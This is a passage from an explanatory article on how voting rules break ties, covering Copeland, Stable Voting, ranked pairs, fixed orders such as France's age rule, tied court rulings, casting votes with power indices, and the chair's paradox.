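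An unspecified detail in the main rule can have the same effect. Versions of Copeland's rule differ in how many points they give for a tied head-to-head contest, a value Mattei and colleagues call α. Suppose a beats c and d but loses to b, b ties with c and d, and c beats d. Then a scores 2 and b scores 1 + 2α, so a wins if α is below one half and b if it is above. A chair who can set α after the count can therefore decide whether a or b wins.

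A list of criteria must also cover the case in which a criterion removes some of the tied candidates but not all. Suppose 18 voters cast these ballots:

- 6 rank a, b, c
- 3 rank b, a, c
- 3 rank b, c, a
- 4 rank c, a, b
- 2 rank c, b, a

Under plurality, candidates a, b and c tie with six votes each. Suppose the tie is broken first by most head-to-head wins among the tied candidates, then by fewest last places. Candidate a beats b by 10 to 8, b beats c by 12 to 6, and a and c are level, so a and b have one win each and c drops out. If the first criterion is now applied again to a and b alone, a wins because a beats b. If the count moves on to last places, b wins because b has four and a has five.

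### Coincidental ties and built-in ties

The five-voter Borda tie is a numerical coincidence. If any one voter swaps x or y with a neighbouring candidate, the tie disappears. Ties like this become rarer as the electorate grows, so in a large election the second criterion will almost never matter.

Copeland's rule is different because some of its ties occur even when no head-to-head contest is close. If a million voters cast each ballot in the three-voter Condorcet cycle, the winner of each contest gets two million votes to the loser's one million, but each candidate still has exactly one win. Thousands of voters could change their minds without breaking the tie.

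With four candidates and an odd number of voters, Copeland's rule returns a tie whenever there is no *Condorcet winner*, a candidate who beats every other head-to-head. There are two possibilities:

- Three candidates form a cycle and all beat the fourth. Second-order Copeland cannot help, because each of the three beat one opponent with a score of 2 and one with a score of 0.
- Two candidates have two wins each and the others have one each. For example, a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a. Second-order Copeland gives a 2 + 1 = 3 and b 1 + 1 = 2, so a wins.

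A cycle of the first kind appeared in a real election, the 2007 Glasgow City Council vote in the Govan ward. Voters were filling four seats under a different system, but Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Stable Voting*, used their ballots to test various single-winner rules. Three of the eleven candidates beat all of the other eight. Among those three, Dornan beat Flanagan by 602 votes, Flanagan beat Hunter by 86, and Hunter beat Dornan by 21. Each would have had nine wins under Copeland's rule. Second-order Copeland would also have left them tied, because each beat the same eight other candidates and one opponent with nine wins.

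The margins do separate the candidates. *Minimax*, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head loss is smallest, picks Dornan, who lost by only 21. Plurality picks Hunter, and a run-off between the top two picks Flanagan. So the choice of second criterion would have decided the election, even though no two totals were equal.

Cycles seem to be much rarer in practice than the 9% that random rankings produce with three candidates. Holliday and Pacuit found a Condorcet winner in all 149 American ranked-ballot elections they examined from a database kept by FairVote, a group that campaigns for ranked voting. They note that these elections officially used instant-runoff voting, and that people might have voted differently under another rule. Still, Copeland's rule needs a second criterion whenever there is a three-way cycle at the top, however many people vote, so that criterion deserves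 as much care as the main rule.

### Avoiding built-in ties lets in spoilers

*Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (Holliday, Norman and colleagues, 2022) uses two properties to prove that no better rule or second criterion can get rid of built-in ties without a drawback elsewhere.

A rule is *quasi-resolute* if it selects exactly one winner whenever no head-to-head contest is tied and no two contests have the same margin. In a large electorate the margins will nearly always differ, so a quasi-resolute rule can have coincidental ties but not built-in ones. Quasi-resoluteness is a much weaker requirement than full resoluteness, and the impossibility proof from the previous section does not apply to it. A symmetry would have to turn each contest into one with the same margin, so no symmetry can move a candidate when all the margins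 differ.

A voting system satisfies *binary gamma* if a candidate who wins an election, and who would also win a two-candidate election against a newcomer, is still among the winners when the newcomer joins. This rules out one kind of spoiler, which plurality allows. Polling suggests that Al Gore would have beaten George W. Bush in Florida in 2000 if Ralph Nader had not run, and Gore would presumably have beaten Nader in a two-way race, but Gore lost when all three ran.

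The theorem is that no voting rule for elections with up to four candidates is anonymous, neutral, quasi-resolute and compatible with binary gamma. With up to three candidates, several known rules, including Minimax, have all four properties.

The following margins, adapted from an example by Holliday, Mossé and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Voting and the Splitting of Cycles*, show where the conflict comes from:

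- d beats a by 12
- a beats c by 10
- b beats c by 8
- c beats d by 6
- d beats b by 4
- b beats a by 2

Suppose a rule resolves three-candidate cycles as Minimax does, by electing the candidate with the smallest loss. If a does not run, there is a cycle among b, c and d, and b wins with a loss of 4. Since b beats a, binary gamma requires b to win when a joins. If b does not run, there is a cycle among a, c and d, and d wins with a loss of 6. Since d beats b, binary gamma requires d to win when b joins. So both b and d must win the four-way election, even though all six margins differ.

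A rule that always picks one winner must break one of these guarantees. Minimax elects b, whose worst loss is 4, even though d beats b head-to-head and would have won if b had not run. *Ranked pairs*, which accepts the largest victories first and skips any that contradict those already accepted, elects d. Under this rule a is the spoiler, because b would have won without a.

This example covers only rules that elect the candidate with the smallest loss in a cycle. The theorem's proof covers all the others by first showing that if any rule had the four properties, then so would some rule that uses only the head-to-head margins. A SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a list of logical conditions, then found no such rule. The translation into logic was checked with the proof assistant Lean. The conflict needs at least 11 voters because four candidates have six head-to-head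 contests, the margins must be all odd or all even, and six different odd margins go up to at least 11.

Rules therefore divide into two groups. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze's Beat Path are quasi-resolute and allow spoilers. *Split Cycle*, which ignores the weakest victory in every cycle and elects everyone who is then undefeated, satisfies binary gamma and has built-in ties. In the four-candidate example, it elects both b and d. No anonymous and neutral second criterion can make Split Cycle quasi-resolute and keep binary gamma.

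Giving up neutrality removes the conflict. One rule puts the candidates in a fixed order and elects the highest one whom no lower candidate beats head-to-head. It always produces one winner, and adding a candidate whom the winner beats never changes the result.

Holliday and Pacuit prefer to weaken binary gamma. Their rule, Stable Voting, uses a second criterion to choose among Split Cycle's winners. It goes through the head-to-head contests from the largest margin to the smallest, and elects the first undefeated candidate who would also win if the opponent in that contest had not run. In the example, d beats b by 4 and would win without b, while b beats a by only 2 and would win without a, so d is elected. Binary gamma requires b to win, but Stable Voting rejects b only in favour of a candidate with the same kind of claim and a larger margin, which seems a better justification than most.

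In simulations with random ballots, Stable Voting produced fewer ties than the other rules tested for electorates of up to about 5,000 voters. Its share of ties fell as the number of candidates grew, while for many other rules it rose. However, finding the winner can take a lot of computing time. One implementation could comfortably handle about 20 candidates, and *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) places the problem in a class believed to be harder than the NP-complete problems. Ranking the winner higher on a ballot can also make that candidate lose, though in the simulations this happened far less often than under instant-runoff voting.

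### When the second criterion breaks the first rule's promise

A second criterion can also make a rule lose a property that it has when there are no ties. Suppose a, b and c form a cycle in which every margin is 1, and a fourth candidate, d, loses to a by 3 votes and to b and c by 1 each. Stable Voting elects a only because a beat d by a larger margin than b and c did. Without d, the three would tie. When all the margins differ, candidates like d have no effect on who wins under Stable Voting.

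The best-known case concerns ranked pairs and near-identical candidates. *Clones* are candidates whom every voter ranks next to one another. A rule is *independent of clones* if adding or removing a clone never changes which other candidates can win, or whether any of the clones can. Plurality fails this test badly because clones split their supporters' votes. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) introduced both the property and ranked pairs, a rule that was at least "almost always" independent of clones.

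Ranked pairs accepts victories in order of size, so it needs a way to order victories of the same size. Tideman proposed trying every possible order and counting as a winner every candidate who wins under at least one of them. This is an example of *parallel universes tie-breaking*.

Two years later, Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, found an election in which this goes wrong. It has nine voters and seven candidates: a, b, c, d, e, f and b′, a clone of b. Seven candidates have 21 head-to-head contests, and with nine voters only five margins are possible (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9), so many contests must have equal margins. In this case ten have a margin of 3:

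- a, b, b′ and c all beat d
- d beats e
- e beats b and b′
- b and b′ beat f
- f beats a

The other contests have a margin of 1. Among them, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a.

For a to win, the rule must skip f's victory over a. It does so if it has already accepted that a beats d, d beats e, e beats b′ and b′ beats f, since a is then above f. It can also accept b's victory over d before it reaches e's victory over b, which keeps b above e. That leaves a, b and c above everyone else. If the rule accepts a's victory over b and b's victory over c before it reaches c's victory over a, then a wins.

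Without b′, the chain that puts a above f has to run through b, which places b below e and d. Since c beats d, b is now also below c, and b's victory over c no longer counts. But c's victory over a does count, so c finishes first. Candidate a can therefore win only if b′ runs. When both clones ran, one was near the top and kept c below it, and the other was near the bottom and kept f below it, although all nine voters ranked the two side by side.

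Zavist and Tideman repaired the rule by designating one voter to break ties. The repaired rule orders victories of the same size by how high that voter ranks their preferred candidate in each pair, and then by how high they rank the other. If the voter ranks some candidates equally, a random process orders them. Clones are next to each other on the designated voter's ballot, so the tie-breaker can no longer separate them, and the repaired rule is completely independent of clones.

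But the repair violates anonymity. According to *Split Cycle* (2020), Tideman later suggested letting each voter break the tie in turn and counting every candidate who wins at least once as a winner. This treats voters equally and keeps independence of clones, but it can return several winners, so it may need another tie-breaker.

The damage is limited in large elections, where equal margins are uncommon. In a committee of nine, they are unavoidable once there are four candidates. Many implementations of ranked pairs use an order of the pairs set before the count, which makes the winner easy to calculate but, like any fixed order, violates neutrality. Tideman's original version is neutral, but Brill and Fischer prove in *The Price of Neutrality for the Ranked Pairs Method* that deciding whether a given candidate wins under it is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast general method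 for doing so.

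## Fixed orders among candidates and rules that favour the status quo

When voters mark only one name, a second criterion does not help. A simple alternative is a *fixed order* of the candidates, in which the tied candidate ranked highest wins. The order can follow the alphabet, age, length of service or the order of names on the ballot paper, or it can put the current office-holder first. The rule that a tied motion fails is also a fixed order, with "no" always ranked above "yes". These rules are anonymous but not neutral.

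### What the advantage is worth

Suppose an even number n of voters choose between candidates a and b, and a comes first in the fixed order. Then a needs n/2 votes to win, and b needs n/2 + 1. The order has the same effect as giving candidate a an extra half vote, which turns a tie into a win for a and never changes any other result.

Now suppose each voter tosses a fair coin, and let T be the chance of a tie, which is roughly √(2/(πn)). The candidates are equally likely to lead the count, so each leads with probability (1 − T)/2. Candidate a also wins every tie, so a's overall chance of winning is

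(1 − T)/2 + T = 1/2 + T/2.

| Voters | Chance of a tie | Favoured candidate wins | Rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 68.75% | 31.25% |
| 10 | 24.6% | 62.3% | 37.7% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| 2,802 | 1.5% | 50.75% | 49.25% |
| 280,200 | 0.15% | 50.08% | 49.92% |

The advantage shrinks as the number of voters grows, from big in a committee to tiny in a city. These figures are probably too high for most public elections, because real voters don't choose as if by tossing a fair coin. If the probability that a voter chooses a varies between elections with a standard deviation of five percentage points, a wins about 50.14% of the time with 2,802 voters. There is no advantage when turnout is odd.

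A fixed order favours the same candidate in every tie. If the committee of four makes 100 choices between a and b, it will tie about 37 or 38 times, and a will win all of those ties. So a wins about 69 choices and b about 31. If the members draw a new order by lot before each choice, a and b win about 50 each. Each drawn order still favours one candidate as much as alphabetical order does, but the favoured candidate varies from vote to vote. If the members draw an order once and keep it, both candidates have an equal chance of coming first in the draw, but the one that does then wins every tie.

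A fixed order can also favour the same party in many places at once. Suppose two parties contest 1,000 towns, each with 2,802 voters who choose between them by coin flip, and the law breaks ties alphabetically. About 15 towns will tie, and the party that comes first in the alphabet will win all of them. If each tied town drew lots instead, that party would win seven or eight, give or take two.

Incumbency is a less permanent advantage than alphabetical order, since a challenger who wins becomes the incumbent. Two equally popular candidates would each hold office half the time in the long run, but they would swap less often than if ties were broken at random. In the committee of four, the chair would change hands at about 31% of elections instead of 50%.

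Breaking ties by age or seniority always favours the same one of two rivals, but people who stay long enough move up the ranking as those above them leave. Under alphabetical order, Zimmerman always ranks below Adams. Seniority is therefore fairer than alphabetical order over a whole career, though this doesn't help someone who stands only once.

### The older list wins in France

French municipal elections, in which voters choose between lists of candidates, use age to break ties. If no list gets more than half the votes, there is a second round, in which the leading list receives half the seats as a bonus and all the lists share the rest in proportion to their votes. If the leading lists tie, Article L. 262 of the electoral code awards the bonus to "la liste dont les candidats ont la moyenne d'âge la plus élevée", the list whose candidates have the highest average age.

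A further sentence, which the Tribunal administratif de Montpellier (2020) quotes in full, covers the last proportional seat. If the lists are tied there too, that seat goes "au plus âgé des candidats susceptibles d'être proclamés élus", the oldest of the candidates who could be elected.

The rule decided the election in Plouasne, a commune in Brittany, on 22 March 2026. The lists led by Michel Daugan and Élisabeth Bordeau received 514 votes each, and Daugan's won because its candidates were older on average. The Tribunal administratif de Rennes, in *Élections municipales de Plouasne* (2026), records the result as 15 seats to 4. Daugan's list received a bonus of half the 19 seats, rounded up to ten, and five of the other nine, so the rule gave it 11 more seats than Bordeau's.

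The age rule applies only when a relative lead is enough to win. In Saint-Brice, a corrected count produced a first-round tie at 178 votes each. The Tribunal administratif de Melun (2026) annulled the result, so the commune had to hold a second round.

*Proposition de loi relative à l'organisation d'un troisième tour en cas d'égalité* (2026), a bill by the French senators Brulin, Cukierman and colleagues, lists six communes where age decided the 2026 election. In Val-de-Scie, the two leading lists had 642 votes each. The senators trace the age rule to a decision that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, made in 1861, which followed earlier practice.

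They argue that age has nothing to do with the vote, and that the rule breaks the principle of equal suffrage. The second claim needs qualifying because the rule satisfies anonymity, meaning that it doesn't give any voter more power because of who they are. It does fail neutrality, because 642 votes for the older list counted for more than 642 for the younger one. The bill would replace the age rule with a third round of voting, followed by a draw by lot if the lists tie again.

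Ten years earlier, members of the National Assembly tried to reverse the rule. *Amendement n° 1159* (Corre, Hammadi and colleagues, 2016) proposed replacing the word "âgé" (old) with "jeune" (young) in several articles on local elections. *Amendement n° 1549* (Hammadi, Corre and colleagues, 2016) extended the reversal to larger communes, the Corsican Assembly, deputies and some senators. The Assembly adopted both amendments, yet the text that courts applied to municipal elections in 2026 still favours the older list. A younger-wins rule would be just as far from neutral as the present one, so its supporters would need to argue that young candidates deserve compensation for some disadvantage.

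There is some evidence for that argument. Brulin and colleagues report that fewer than 4% of mayors were under 40 in 2020. Official figures from collectivites-locales.gouv.fr (2025) put the share of young people among local officials at between 4% and 11%, depending on the post. But there seems to be no study of who has actually benefited from the age rule. The official figures also show that women make up 43.7% of officials under 40 and 41.3% of officials of all ages, so an age rule could slightly favour men in contests between individuals. This effect should be smaller between lists that alternate men and women.

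The parliamentary report *visant à harmoniser le mode de scrutin aux élections municipales* (Lingemann, 2025) describes how French communes with fewer than 1,000 inhabitants, about 70% of the total, used to elect individual candidates, and recommends moving them to lists. Parliament made the change in time for the March 2026 elections. An age rule used to settle ties between individual candidates in these communes, but breaking a tie between two lists can now decide who controls the council.

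### When a tied motion fails

Parliamentary procedure, the rules that clubs, councils and legislatures use to run meetings, normally requires more votes for a motion than against it. A tied motion therefore fails, and the status quo remains.

The best argument for this default is stability. Suppose a council splits 5–5 over whether the main street should be one-way. If tied motions passed, one half could make it one-way in January, the other half could change it back in February, and so on for years without anybody changing their mind. If tied motions fail, the street stays as it is until somebody is persuaded. Changes also take money and effort, and people have made plans around the existing arrangement, so it seems reasonable to require a majority for them. For similar reasons, the Speaker of the British House of Commons by custom uses a casting vote to keep things as they are.

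This argument is much weaker for elections. A council can leave a street as it is, but when an official's term ends, someone has to be chosen for the next one. The incumbent has no more claim to it than anybody else.

The main objection to favouring the status quo is that the status quo often depends on how somebody phrases the question. Suppose a town's contract with a bus company expires in December, and the council is evenly split on keeping the company. The motion "that the council renew the contract" fails, and the buses stop. The motion "that the council look for another company when the contract ends" also fails, and its opponents will say that the council has decided to keep the present one.

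One reply is to define the status quo as whatever would happen if the council never met, so the contract's expiry is the default regardless of the motion's wording. This is an improvement, but it gives the power to settle a tie to whoever chose the expiry date. If the original contract had renewed automatically, the same 5–5 split would have kept the buses running.

*Robert's Rules of Order*, the manual that many American organisations use, explicitly lets a chair's ruling stand when the vote on an appeal against it is tied. The question in an appeal is whether to sustain the ruling, so on the ordinary principle a tie would overturn it. The manual treats the ruling as a decision already made, which only a majority should reverse, so a tie preserves it however the question is worded.

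### The equally divided Supreme Court

Courts of appeal use the same default. If the justices of the US Supreme Court split evenly, the ruling of the court below stands. The Court has nine members, so a tie usually requires a vacancy or a *recusal*, in which a justice stays out of a case.

In 2023, Oklahoma's charter school board approved St. Isidore of Seville, a Catholic online school. Charter schools are publicly funded but usually privately run, and St. Isidore would have been the first religious one in the country. The state's attorney general sued, and in 2024 the Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled that the school's contract broke state law and the US Constitution's ban on establishing a religion. The school and the board appealed, arguing that the Constitution's protection of religious freedom required the state to include religious schools.

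In *Oklahoma Statewide Charter School Board v. Drummond* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court split 4–4, with Justice Amy Coney Barrett taking no part. Its ruling was one sentence long: "The judgment is affirmed by an equally divided Court." The Court gave no reasons and did not reveal how each justice voted. Howe points out in *Split Supreme Court blocks first religious charter school in Oklahoma* that neither outcome had five votes.

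It isn't obvious that this preserved the status quo. The board had already approved the school and signed a contract before the state court undid the arrangement. If the state court had upheld the contract, the same eight justices with the same opinions would have let the school open. The rule leaves the most recent judgment in place, even though that judgment may itself have been a big change.

The Court treats a tied ruling as no precedent, which limits the damage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Religious Charter Schools Remain Unlawful in Oklahoma After Supreme Court Judgment* (2025), the tie left open whether charter schools count as government bodies, and whether states may, or must, fund religious ones. The result is final for the parties, but others can raise the same questions again. This seems right, but it means that the law can differ from place to place. If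 two lower courts disagreed and the justices tied in both appeals, both rulings would stand.

The question came back in February 2026, when the Oklahoma board rejected a proposed Jewish charter school. Several members said they supported the school but felt constrained by the earlier rulings (Walsh, *Oklahoma Board Rejects Jewish Charter as Supreme Court Fight Looms*, 2026). In September a federal judge found that the state was discriminating against schools solely for their religious character and ordered it to stop excluding the school's foundation from the charter programme (Raymond, *Oklahoma must allow taxpayer-funded religious charter school, judge rules*, 2026).

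If this ruling survives in the lower courts, Barrett sits out again and the other eight justices split 4–4 again, Oklahoma would have to admit the Jewish school after being forbidden to admit the Catholic one, even though no justice had changed their mind. According to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Deadlocks in Loss for Religious Charter School* (2025), it is unclear whether Barrett would sit out again, since she gave no reason for her first recusal but is a close friend of an adviser to the Catholic school.

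### What people can game, and what they can't

If ties are broken alphabetically, a candidate could gain by adopting a name that starts with A. The tie-breaker alone is worth only half a vote, which hardly justifies the trouble. The incentive is stronger if the ballot paper is also alphabetical, since some voters pick the first name they see. A tie-breaker based on ballot position likewise adds to the advantage of the candidate listed first. If the first person to file gets the top line, candidates will queue for it. Drawing the ballot order by lot removes the incentives to change names and to queue.

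The French age rule is also open to gaming, because the average age covers every candidate, including those at the bottom of the list who are unlikely to win a seat. On a list of 19, replacing a 30-year-old in last place with an 87-year-old raises the average by three years.

Agenda-setters have more opportunity than candidates to exploit tie-breaking rules, because small councils and committees tie much more often than electorates. They can choose a motion's wording or expiry date, and also what to propose first. Suppose a committee is evenly split between two building sites. If the motion is to buy site B, an amendment to replace B with A fails on a tie, and the final vote is on B. If somebody had proposed A first, B would have needed the majority. Litigants similarly have reason to care which court hears their case first, since a tie in the highest court leaves in place the ruling of that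 first court or of an intermediate one.

A fixed order is predictable, cheap and easy to check. Nobody has to organise another election or supervise a draw, and if the order is based on age, anyone with the candidates' birth dates can verify the result on election night. If the order is complete, nobody has any discretion over the tie itself. To be complete, an age rule for lists has to specify, for instance, whether to count ages in years or days.

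Some discretion remains over the count, however. In Plouasne, officials had rejected a ballot for Bordeau's list because it had two red spots on the back, and French law excludes ballots with marks that could identify the voter. The Rennes court decided that the spots were accidental, which put Bordeau ahead by 515 to 514. It also found that one proxy vote was irregular, and nobody could know which list it was for. If it was for Bordeau, the true result was another 514–514 tie, which Daugan's older list would have won again. The court annulled the whole election.

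Rejecting the spotted ballot turned a narrow Bordeau win into a Daugan win under the age rule, whereas a draw by lot would have given each an even chance. Everyone in the room could work out the result from the birth dates. Bordeau complained that the outgoing mayor and an assessor from the mayor's list had rejected the ballot over the objection of an assessor from the other side. Daugan replied that the objection came only after the count had shown a tie.

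## Casting votes and unequal voters

With a *casting vote*, a designated person breaks a tie after seeing the count, whereas a fixed order settles every tie before anyone votes. The holder may choose any of the tied candidates, so a casting vote need not violate neutrality, but it can give the holder far more influence than anyone else. The size of this advantage depends on whether the holder also votes in the ordinary count.

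### Outsiders and voting chairs

A four-member committee could break 2–2 ties by asking an outsider, who otherwise never votes, to decide. Or it could let one of the four, the chair, vote with the others and also break ties. Both arrangements always settle a yes-or-no question, but they distribute influence very differently.

Researchers usually measure a voter's influence in one of two ways. The *Banzhaf index* is the probability that a voter's ballot decides the result when everybody else votes by tossing a fair coin. The *Shapley–Shubik index* is the probability that a voter turns a losing group into a winning one when voters join the group one at a time in a random order. Exactly one voter does this in any order, so all the voters' Shapley–Shubik indices add up to 1, while their Banzhaf indices generally don't.

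With an outsider breaking ties, the four-member committee works exactly like a majority vote among five people. If the members split 4–0 or 3–1, a fifth vote could not change the result, so the outsider's silence doesn't matter. If they split 2–2, the outsider decides, just as a fifth member would. The outsider's Banzhaf index is the chance that the members split 2–2 when each votes by a fair coin flip, which is 6/16, or 3/8. Each member's index is also 3/8, because all five voters have the same influence on the result. The Shapley–Shubik index is 1/5 for everyone.

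A voting chair needs only one ally, since 2–2 is a win for the chair's side. The chair's ballot therefore decides the result unless the other three members are unanimous, which happens in 2 of the 8 ways they can vote, so the chair's Banzhaf index is 3/4. An ordinary member's ballot matters only when the other two ordinary members both oppose the chair, which also happens in 2 of 8 cases, so an ordinary member's index is 1/4. If members join in a random order, the chair turns a losing group into a winning one by arriving second or third, so the chair's Shapley–Shubik index is 1/2 and the others have 1/6 each. Dhar and colleagues use the same committee as an example of an unfair rule.

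| Committee | Banzhaf: tie-breaker | Banzhaf: each other voter | Shapley–Shubik: tie-breaker | Shapley–Shubik: each other voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 members and an outsider | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 4 members, one a voting chair | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 10 members and an outsider | 0.246 | 0.246 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 10 members, one a voting chair | 0.492 | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.089 |

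In a committee with an even number n of members, a voting chair has 2(n − 1)/(n − 2) times the influence of an ordinary member on both measures. This ratio is 3 in a committee of four and approaches 2 as the committee grows, as expected for someone with two votes.

Under both arrangements, absences change how much influence a casting vote gives. If one of the four members is ill, the remaining three can't tie on a yes-or-no question, so the outsider loses all influence. A voting chair on a committee of five has no extra influence unless somebody is away. *Robert's Rules of Order* avoids this by giving a chair who is a member what amounts to one ordinary vote, cast last. The chair may vote whenever it would change the result, including to create a tie and so defeat a motion.

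### Speakers, vice presidents and judges

The Speaker of the British House of Commons votes only to break ties, and so is an outsider in this sense. However, *Speaker Denison's rule*, a custom named after a nineteenth-century Speaker, leaves the Speaker little to decide. The Speaker votes for further discussion where possible, and otherwise for the status quo. A tied bill therefore passes its first and second readings, after which debate continues, but fails at its third. The Speaker also votes for the government's budget and against motions of no confidence.

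Anybody who knows the custom can predict the vote, so the Speaker has almost no personal influence. In effect, the custom is a fixed ranking of the two options for each type of motion. It differs from the ordinary principle that tied motions fail mainly at the early stages, where a tied bill survives and members have time to change their minds. Ties in the Commons are also rare. When John Bercow used the casting vote in April 2019, no Speaker had done so for 26 years.

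The vice president of the United States breaks ties in the Senate and may vote either way. On 1 July 2025, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2025), senators split 50–50 on H.R. 1, the Trump administration's tax and spending bill, and Vice President J.D. Vance voted yes. All 51 people on the winning side were equally decisive, because the bill would have failed if any one of them had switched. A vice president who opposes a tied bill doesn't need to vote, because the bill fails without their vote.

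Ballotpedia's *Tie-breaking votes cast by vice presidents in the Senate* counts 309 such votes by 38 vice presidents as of 21 January 2026, or a little over one a year since 1789. The total is approximate, and the U.S. Senate warns that its own historical list may be incomplete. Kamala Harris cast the most, 33 in four years, while Joe Biden cast none in eight years. JD Vance had cast eight by January 2026.

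If all 100 senators voted by tossing coins, 8% of votes would tie, and the vice president would have the same Banzhaf index as a senator. In practice, the vice president's influence depends on how the parties split the seats, as Harris's and Biden's records show. The vice president decides every vote in which two 50-seat parties vote as blocs, but almost none when one party has 55 seats. The indices are useful for comparing sets of rules, but they don't predict who will matter in a given year.

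In the Canadian provinces of Ontario and New Brunswick, the returning officer, who runs the election in a constituency, has a casting vote if candidates tie. British returning officers who were local voters once had the same power but lost it after a by-election at Helston in 1866, and tied British candidates now draw lots. Giving the officer a casting vote is quick and always produces a winner, but it requires an official whose job is to be impartial to pick a side, and the same official may have ruled on the doubtful ballots that produced the tie.

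Voting chairs are common in courts and committees. *Where Power Resides in Committees* (Granic and Wagner, 2018) lists the constitutional courts of France, Italy and Spain, committees of the Swiss National Council, and the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court. A well-known case is the International Court's advisory opinion of July 1996 on the legality of nuclear weapons. One of the Court's 15 judges had died, and the other 14 split 7–7 on the central paragraph. It passed on the casting vote of the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui.

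With 15 judges, each has a Banzhaf index of 0.21. The vacancy left 14 judges, which raised the president's index to 0.42 and lowered every other judge's to 0.19.

The 1996 tie also hid a three-way disagreement. The paragraph stated that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict, but that the Court could not say whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Three of the seven judges who voted against it thought that using nuclear weapons was always unlawful, while the other four had different objections. The president's casting vote therefore preserved a compromise that critics attacked from opposite directions, rather than deciding between a pro-nuclear and an anti-nuclear side.

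### Handing the tie to another body

A constitution can also give the casting vote to a whole institution. If no US presidential candidate wins a majority of the 538 electoral votes, as in a 269–269 tie, the House of Representatives chooses the president in a *contingent election*. Each state's delegation has one vote, so Wyoming's only representative counts for as much as California's 52 combined. A candidate needs the votes of 26 states to win.

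The only contingent election to follow an exact tie was in 1801. At the time, each elector cast two votes without saying which was for president, and the Democratic-Republican candidates, Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr, finished with 73 electoral votes each. Their party had intended Jefferson to be president. The decision went to the outgoing House, where the Federalists had a majority of members, so the losing party had a large say in which of its opponents would win.

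Jefferson won eight of the 16 states on each of the first 35 ballots, one short of a majority. The Maryland and Vermont delegations were evenly divided and counted for neither candidate. On the 36th ballot several Federalists cast blank votes, which gave Jefferson both states and a total of ten. The Twelfth Amendment, ratified in 1804, separated the votes for president and vice president, so running mates could no longer tie.

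The House can also tie, because there are now 50 states and a delegation with an even number of members can split evenly. If the House has not chosen a president by inauguration day, the vice president-elect acts as president until it does. If no vice-presidential candidate wins an electoral majority, the Senate chooses the vice president, and a candidate needs the votes of 51 of the 100 senators. Some scholars doubt that the sitting vice president could break a 50–50 tie, because the Constitution requires a majority of the whole number of senators.

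Whichever party controls more state delegations will probably win any tie, even though the procedure doesn't name a party. In practice, that party has the same kind of advantage as the candidate listed first when ties are broken alphabetically, though the other party can win the advantage back in elections.

### The chair's paradox

The power to break ties can only help a voting chair on a yes-or-no question, but it can hurt the chair when there are three or more options. According to Brams, Felsenthal and Maoz, the political theorist Robin Farquharson proved in 1969 that a chair with both a regular and a tie-breaking vote can do worse under plurality than with the regular vote alone.

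Suppose three people choose between a, b and c by plurality, and the option the chair voted for wins any tie. Their preferences form a Condorcet cycle:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | a | b | c |
| Voter 2 | b | c | a |
| Voter 3 | c | a | b |

If everyone votes sincerely, there is a three-way tie and the chair elects a. But suppose all three know one another's preferences and think ahead.

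1. The chair votes for a. If voters 2 and 3 pick the same option, it wins whatever the chair does. If they pick different options, the chair's choice wins, either by 2–1 or by breaking a three-way tie. So voting for a is never worse than voting for something else, and is sometimes better.
2. Voter 3 expects this, and votes for c. Now a will win unless voters 2 and 3 agree on another option. Voter 3 has no reason to help b, which is their last choice, and a vote for c can only replace a with something voter 3 likes better.
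3. Voter 2 expects both of these votes, and also votes for c. A vote for b would produce a three-way tie, and the chair would elect a, voter 2's last choice. A vote for c elects voter 2's second choice.

So c wins by 2–1, and the chair gets the worst possible result. Only voter 2 misstates their preferences. The chair's power causes this, because voter 2 knows exactly what will happen if the committee ties. If the members settled ties by lot, all three would be in equivalent positions, and the other two would have no reason to combine against the chair in particular.

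This cycle is the chair's worst case, and the average over all possible preferences is less dramatic. Suppose each member is equally likely to have any of the six rankings. These are the chances that each person's first choice wins:

| | Everyone votes sincerely | Everyone votes strategically |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 77.8% | 61.1% |
| Each other member | 55.6% | 63.9% |

Strategic voting turns a large advantage for the chair into a small disadvantage, but this result depends on the assumptions. In one case in 18, both other members rank the chair's favourite last and disagree about which rival is best, so they have to guess which one to back. The table is calculated as if they always agree on one, with each getting their way half the time. If they fail to agree more than a third of the time, the chair is ahead again. The chair also regains the advantage if members can be indifferent between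 options.

### What the paradox depends on

The argument assumes that members know one another's preferences. Suppose voter 2 isn't sure whether the chair's favourite is a or b, and values b at 1, c at 1/2 and a at 0. Voter 3 still votes for c. If voter 2 also votes for c, c wins. If voter 2 votes for b, the chair's favourite wins. So voter 2 should vote for b if the chance that the chair favours b is more than one half. If voter 2 does so and the chair in fact prefers a, then a wins and the paradox disappears, so the chair gains from not revealing its preference.

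Granic's *The Bayesian chair voting game* finds the same in a general model of committees whose ordinary members don't know what the chair wants. The chair's favourite wins in some of the model's equilibria. Participants' behaviour in a laboratory experiment closely matched the model's predictions.

The argument also assumes that members can't make binding deals. If the chair could commit to voting for b, voter 2 would vote for b as well, and the chair would get its second choice instead of its last. A promise would not be enough, because if voter 2 voted for b, the chair could break the promise, vote for a and win the three-way tie. If any two members can make a binding deal, some pair could agree to replace any result with one they both prefer. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer c to a, the chair and voter 2 both prefer b to c, and the chair and voter 3 both prefer a to b.

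Even when members know each other's preferences and make no deals, the reasoning demands a lot from them. There is another *equilibrium*, a combination of votes that no single member can improve on by switching. The chair and voter 3 vote for a, voter 2 votes for b, and a wins. *The Trembling Chairman Paradox* (Alós-Ferrer, 2022) shows that an equilibrium in which the chair gets their preferred outcome survives a standard test of whether people would stick to their votes if everyone had a tiny chance of making a mistake. Only a stricter test, which assumes that mistakes are much rarer when they do more harm to the voter making them, rules out every result except the paradoxical one.

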